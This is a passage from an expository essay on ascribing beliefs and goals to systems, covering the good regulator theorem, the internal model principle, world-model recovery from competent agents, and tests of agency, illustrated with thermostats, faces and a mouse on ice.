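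Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this, since he lets observers choose how much accuracy to trade for brevity. But once an observer has chosen the goal and the variables, how much the model improves prediction is still a fact about the system's behaviour.

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks ability rather than interest. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a system's abilities in controlled settings first, then compare its behaviour with the best that a system with those abilities could do. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and generalises across tasks. The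 same paper states that experiments on behaviour can identify a goal if the system is fully observable, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer can design those environments. It describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Carrying a belief to a new task

A more demanding test is to infer a belief from one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. The two people described earlier had indistinguishable umbrella habits, although one gave rain a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.8. If each is offered a ticket that costs 60 pence and pays £1 if it rains, only the second should buy it, because the ticket is worth 50 pence to the first person and 80 pence to the second. This assumes that they use the same belief in both tasks and that money is worth as much to them in the rain as in dry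 weather.

A change of circumstances also tests the goal attributed to the thermostat. Suppose someone rewires the heater to blow cold air. A person who wanted a warm room would soon switch it off, but the thermostat keeps signalling "heat" after every "cold" reading. The copied rule predicts this, unlike the goal of a warm room. An observer can still say that the thermostat believes heating warms the room, but must add that no reading will change this belief.

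Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) ran a test of this kind on people in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*. They placed faces on a plane whose two dimensions captured the main differences in shape among a large sample of scanned faces. They assumed that each person has a *subjective distribution* over this plane, which gives the probability of each face in that person's experience. Ten people chose the more familiar of two faces in one task and the odd one out of three in another.

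Houlsby and colleagues wrote a separate model of an ideal Bayesian observer for each task. In the familiarity task, the observer prefers the face with the higher subjective probability. In the odd-one-out task, it compares three hypotheses about which two pictures are noisy views of the same face and which one shows a different face. In 90% of the odd-one-out trials, the three faces were equally far apart, so only the subjective distribution could help the observer choose. Both models allowed for noise and bias in perception and choice. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to infer each person's subjective distribution from their choices, separately for each task.

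The distributions differed greatly between people, but the two inferred for the same person, one from each task, were significantly more alike than those of different people (p = 0.00005 for the comparison within the familiarity task and p = 0.047 within the odd-one-out task). On repeated trials, people gave the same answer 76% of the time in the familiarity task and 62% in the odd-one-out task. People who answered more consistently also had more similar distributions in the two tasks, so noisy answers may explain some of the remaining difference between a person's two distributions.

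A distribution inferred from either task predicted choices in the other significantly better than chance. For the odd-one-out task, predictions based on the familiarity data were about as accurate as those based on the odd-one-out data (p = 0.84 for the difference). With only ten people, this doesn't prove that the two were equally accurate.

Houlsby and colleagues also tested other explanations:

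- People might have picked the most or least familiar face as the odd one out. Models that did this predicted much worse, sometimes close to chance.
- The detailed shapes of the distributions might have been accidents of the method. Replacing each one with a single bell curve of the same mean and spread made the predictions significantly worse in both tasks.
- People might have learned direct links from faces to answers, with no underlying distribution. A standard machine-learning method that fits such links predicted less well, though in the odd-one-out task the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.076). It also had no way of predicting one task from the other.

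The experiment shows that one set of ascribed beliefs was useful in two quite different tasks. Someone who invented a new prior for each task could fit both sets of choices afterwards but couldn't have predicted one from the other. The experiment doesn't show that people compute with probabilities, because the method assumes from the start that they are Bayesian observers.

Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024), in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, did something similar for a wider range of concepts. They asked people what they saw in images made of random visual features from a neural network, and used the answers to reconstruct how people picture these concepts. The reconstructions also predicted people's behaviour for new images and in a new task.

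Transfer tests don't refute the degenerate pairs of Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. A pair built from that complete policy fits new tasks as well as old ones. But an observer who has seen only some of the behaviour can't build such a pair, because that would require already knowing the choices the observer is trying to predict.

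## Tying beliefs to the environment the system is in

The consistency equation does not require the ascribed model to match the system's surroundings, and Biehl and Virgo evaluate a machine's actions only within the POMDP that the observer supplies. A thermostat can therefore have the same beliefs in a bedroom and in a warehouse. Several researchers instead ask what follows if a system does well in its real environment.

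### The good regulator claim

The best-known claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) state that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that it has the same structure. They conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

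Conant and Ashby's proof supports a weaker claim. The regulator responds to the system's state, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state. If the different responses lead to different outcomes, settling on one of them would lower the entropy. If they lead to the same outcome, varying the response adds needless complexity. The best and simplest regulator therefore always responds to the same state in the same way, and Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system.

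Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the regulator's rule may prescribe the same response to every state. A lid that is always shut keeps a box's contents dry in any weather, but it is odd to call the lid a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a regulator that always keeps a room at freezing point achieves the lowest possible entropy. Virgo and colleagues add that the proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, so "every" in Conant and Ashby's title claims too much.

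In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper possibly the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He argues that a regulator needs a real model when it has to pass what it has observed through a limited memory. *A generalization of the good regulator theorem* drops the original requirement that the regulator see its whole environment.

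### Regulation read as belief

The 2025 theorem by Virgo and colleagues keeps Conant and Ashby's slogan but changes what it means to have a model. Beliefs are sets of possibilities, as in the possibilistic definition described earlier. The construction has five steps:

1. Treat the agent as a deterministic Moore machine. The environment is a deterministic machine that receives the agent's action, changes state and returns an input. A joint state is a pair (x, y) of an agent state and an environment state.
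2. Choose a *good set* G, which contains the joint states that count as success.
3. Find a *regulating set* R, a non-empty set of joint states inside G that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.
4. Read the agent's state x as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.
5. Read the goal in state x as the set of environment states that G pairs with x.

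These beliefs update consistently because the machines' joint state never leaves R. Suppose the agent is in state x, acts and receives an input. An ideal reasoner who knew only that the environment had been in one of the states paired with x could work out which states it might be in now. R pairs each of these states with the agent's new state, because each was reached from a joint state in R. The belief attached to the agent's new state therefore includes all of them. It may also include others, because the definition allows the agent to forget.

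Conversely, a consistent set of beliefs about the real environment defines a set of joint states that the machines never leave. Because R lies inside G, every ascribed belief implies that the goal is currently met. Together, these results give the theorem that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can ascribe to it consistent beliefs, with the real environment as their model, under which it always believes its goal is met.

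The good set may concern the agent's own states instead of its surroundings. For example, an organism may need to keep its body temperature within a safe range, but the beliefs that the theorem ascribes to it are still about its environment.

### A heater that knows nothing and a thermostat that must know something

Suppose a cabin has a heater that is always on, and enough heat escapes through the walls that the temperature moves one degree towards 21 °C at every step until it reaches 21 °C. The good set contains the whole-number temperatures from 19 to 25. Once the temperature is in this range, it stays there, so the heater is a good regulator even though it has only one internal state. That state stands for the belief that the temperature is between 19 and 25. Because the heater has no other state, connecting it to an accurate thermometer could not change this belief. The doorstop discussed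 in the first section has a trivial model for the same reason.

Now put a thermostat in a room that warms by one degree whenever the heater is on and cools by one degree whenever it is off. After each change, the sensor reads "cold" at 21 or below and "warm" at 22 or above. The thermostat stores the reading and heats in the state "cold". Here are three of its regulating sets and the beliefs they supply:

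| Regulating set | Belief in the state "cold" | Belief in the state "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 21 | 22 |
| Intermediate | 19 to 21 | 22 to 25 |
| Largest | 19 to 24 | 20 to 25 |

With the intermediate set, the thermostat in state "cold" believes that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. It heats, so the room must now be at 20, 21 or 22. A "cold" reading leaves 20 and 21, which are both in the belief attached to "cold". A "warm" reading leaves only 22, which is in the belief attached to "warm".

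No regulating set gives the two states the same belief. If one did, the room could be at the highest temperature in that belief while the thermostat was in the state "cold". The thermostat would then heat the room to one degree above what the belief allows. So the task requires the two states to have different beliefs, which the always-on heater's task did not. The self-copy interpretation also gave the thermostat's states different beliefs, but only because the observer had built a hidden world with matching states.

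The theorem's notion of success is weak, though, because it requires only one starting point from which things go well. Imagine a robot that sees an arrow at the entrance to a maze, walks down a blank corridor and must turn the way the arrow pointed. A robot that always turns left is a good regulator, since the observer can choose a regulating set that contains only mazes with left arrows. The robot then always "believes" that the arrow pointed left. If the regulating set must contain both kinds of maze, the robot has to be in different states at the junction depending on the arrow, because otherwise it would turn the same way in both. Requiring success in more situations therefore requires the agent to remember more distinctions.

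An observer who uses the system's real environment can't make up the hidden world, but they can still choose any goal. If they count every joint state of the system and environment as good, every system is a good regulator, and each of its states can be interpreted as complete ignorance. The theorem also applies to any imagined environment in which the system would succeed, so using the real one is the observer's choice.

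### The internal model principle

Control theory has its own result about models, the internal model principle, which comes from problems where a controller has to cancel a disturbance. Suppose a machine hums in a repeating pattern of four steps, and a device plays the opposite sound. Once the cancellation is perfect, the device's microphone picks up only silence, which carries no information about what to play next, so the device has to go through the same four-step pattern by itself.

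Baltieri and colleagues separate four assumptions in one version of the principle:

1. The system has three parts. The environment changes on its own, the *plant* (the thing to control) responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller observes the plant.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's changes of state no longer depend on what it observes.
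4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the whole system.

The first three assumptions imply that the controller's states form a simplified copy of the whole system, including the controller itself. Adding the fourth gives the usual conclusion that the controller models the environment.

Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate and the third quite strong. A controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin, such as a thermostat in a draughty house, violates the third because it has to keep responding to the noise. Virgo and colleagues drop both assumptions and also cover agents that see only part of their surroundings.

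The Bayesian reading described earlier inverts the copy, so that each controller state stands for the set of world states that map to it. This connects two meanings of "model", the copy that control theorists describe and the expectations that Bayesian psychologists ascribe to people. But the beliefs are restricted, since they do not depend on observations and never overlap, because the copy assigns each world state to a single controller state. The thermostat's largest regulating set gave it overlapping beliefs (19 to 24 and 20 to 25), so the Bayesian definition covers cases that the control-theoretic one excludes.

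Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers systems that don't use one, so neither result shows that acting optimally requires an internal model. The objection seems right about use, since a match between two sets of states doesn't show that the controller uses one as a model of the other.

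### What competence at many goals requires

Richens and colleagues avoid trivial models by requiring much more of the agent. Their agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state, then that one", and must do well at every goal up to a given *depth*, which is the number of sub-goals it must achieve in order. The agent's failure rate is at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

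The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the state directly and acts deterministically. Under these conditions, anyone with access to the agent's policy can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

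The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two bets. In the earlier model, heating makes a cold room warm at the next step with probability 0.4. Suppose the agent will heat a cold room ten times and can bet that the room will warm up either at most r times or more than r times. The second bet wins with probability 0.62 at r = 3, and the first wins with probability 0.63 at r = 4, so a perfect agent switches bets between these two values. An observer who sees only the switch can infer that P lies between about 0.36 and 0.45, and more trials narrow the range.

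For P = 0.4 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the formula gives an error of at most 0.1 at depth 49 and 0.01 at depth 4,801. If the agent's failure rate is 0.75, the same bound of 0.1 requires depth 193. The guarantee is poor for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 49 is about 0.006, six times P.

The result also does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To make a cold room warm at the next step, an agent needs to know only that heating helps, not by how much. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such an agent places no useful limits on the environment's transition probabilities.

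They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on records of random behaviour. More training let the agents handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. This is encouraging, although the environment was very small and the agents saw its state directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents.

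This differs from choosing an interpretation that fits. Richens and colleagues note that the representation theorems of decision theory may assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random, although it need not have learned anything. The random agent fails their test because it does badly at most goals. The self-copy interpretation also fails, because the states, actions and goals are fixed before anyone looks at the policy. The recovered probabilities must match the real ones to within the error bound.

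To use this method, the observer must know that the agent is competent. The method infers the environment from known goals, which is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning. It also shows only that the policy contains information about the environment. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet this standard, even though it makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan, or about what it knows.

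### Adapting when actions have different effects

An agent can do well at many goals in one environment and still fail when the environment starts to work differently. Roughly, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

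Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. The experimenter then makes three kinds of change, each for long enough that the mouse can learn about it:

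- Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. An agent that wants cheese starts going left.
- Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. It then stops responding to the cheese's location, so it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences.
- Make finding cheese independent of the mouse's position. It then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

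Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this type correctly identify the decisions and goals, under the strong assumptions that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter each mechanism freely.

The test also addresses two weaknesses they find in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device descriptions. A system that makes a single two-way choice already has a very short description, so describing it by a goal can't make the description shorter. And a comparison based only on what a system does may count the rock as an agent.

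On its own, the thermostat fails the test, because it would keep signalling "heat" even if someone rewired the heater to blow cold air. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known of the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Likewise, most programs trained by reinforcement learning stop adapting once training ends, so the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't.

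The reasoning also applies to evolution. Suppose bacteria swim towards sugar, and the sugar becomes poisonous. Individual bacteria keep swimming towards it and die, but over many generations the lineage may adapt to avoid it.

Considering a system's origins explains why people call a thermostat purposeful but not a stone of the same complexity. It also makes the test much broader. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, a wider pipe would have led the plumber to choose a bigger rock, so the rock and the plumber together form an agent, although the plumber supplies all the agency. Likewise, the test doesn't settle how much of the thermostat's goal belongs to the device and how much to its makers.

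The observer must also choose what period of time to observe. The mouse learns from earlier trials, but within a single trial its decision rule is as fixed as the thermostat's. An observer who watches only one trial finds no adaptation in either.

### False beliefs and failed agents

Tying beliefs to success makes mistakes hard to describe. In the theorem by Virgo and colleagues, the belief attached to x contains every environment state that R pairs with x. While the agent and its environment are in R, the actual environment state is one of these, so the ascribed belief is never false. If the heater breaks and the room keeps getting colder, no regulating set exists, so the theorem assigns the thermostat no beliefs. Yet people would naturally say that the thermostat still wants a warm room and wrongly expects its signal to bring one.

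One can reply that the observer should choose the interpretation by the system's success under normal conditions, and then keep it when conditions change. Suppose the thermostat's states have the beliefs from the intermediate regulating set, so that "warm" stands for 22 to 25 degrees. If someone holds a lamp near the sensor while the room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat enters the state "warm", and its belief is false because "warm" still stands for 22 to 25 degrees. If the heater breaks, the thermostat believes that the room is warming up when the room is getting colder.

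Virgo and colleagues allow for this by defining a *subjective* good regulator, which meets its ascribed goal according to its ascribed model, even if that model differs from the real environment. The thermostat with the broken heater is still a subjective good regulator. Under the free-energy principle, by contrast, the model always comes from the present dynamics, so a stone in a new climate acquires new beliefs instead of false ones.

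The reply depends on which conditions count as normal. For a device such as a thermostat, the designer can specify the rooms it is meant for. For an organism, the natural candidate is the range of conditions in which its ancestors survived. Neither standard is very precise, because a specification may not cover a sensor that hangs in direct sunlight, and a lineage may have survived in many different places.

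Relying on history also has an odd consequence. If an identical thermostat came together by accident, it would behave exactly the same, but it would have no specification, so no conditions would be normal for it and none of its states could be mistaken. Conversely, a prototype that has never worked has a goal, supplied by its designer's intention, but no record of success that could determine its beliefs.

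Richens and colleagues offer a way to describe an agent's false beliefs without relying on its history or actual success. They assume that the agent does well according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers that model, true or false, with the same error bound. For example, an observer could learn that an agent overestimates how quickly a room warms up. The model is no longer guaranteed to match the world, but the method is still demanding, because one set of probabilities must account for the agent's choices across a wide range of goals. The method can't be applied to the thermostat, which takes no instructions and has only one pattern of behaviour, so what counts as an error in its beliefs still depends on what its makers intended.
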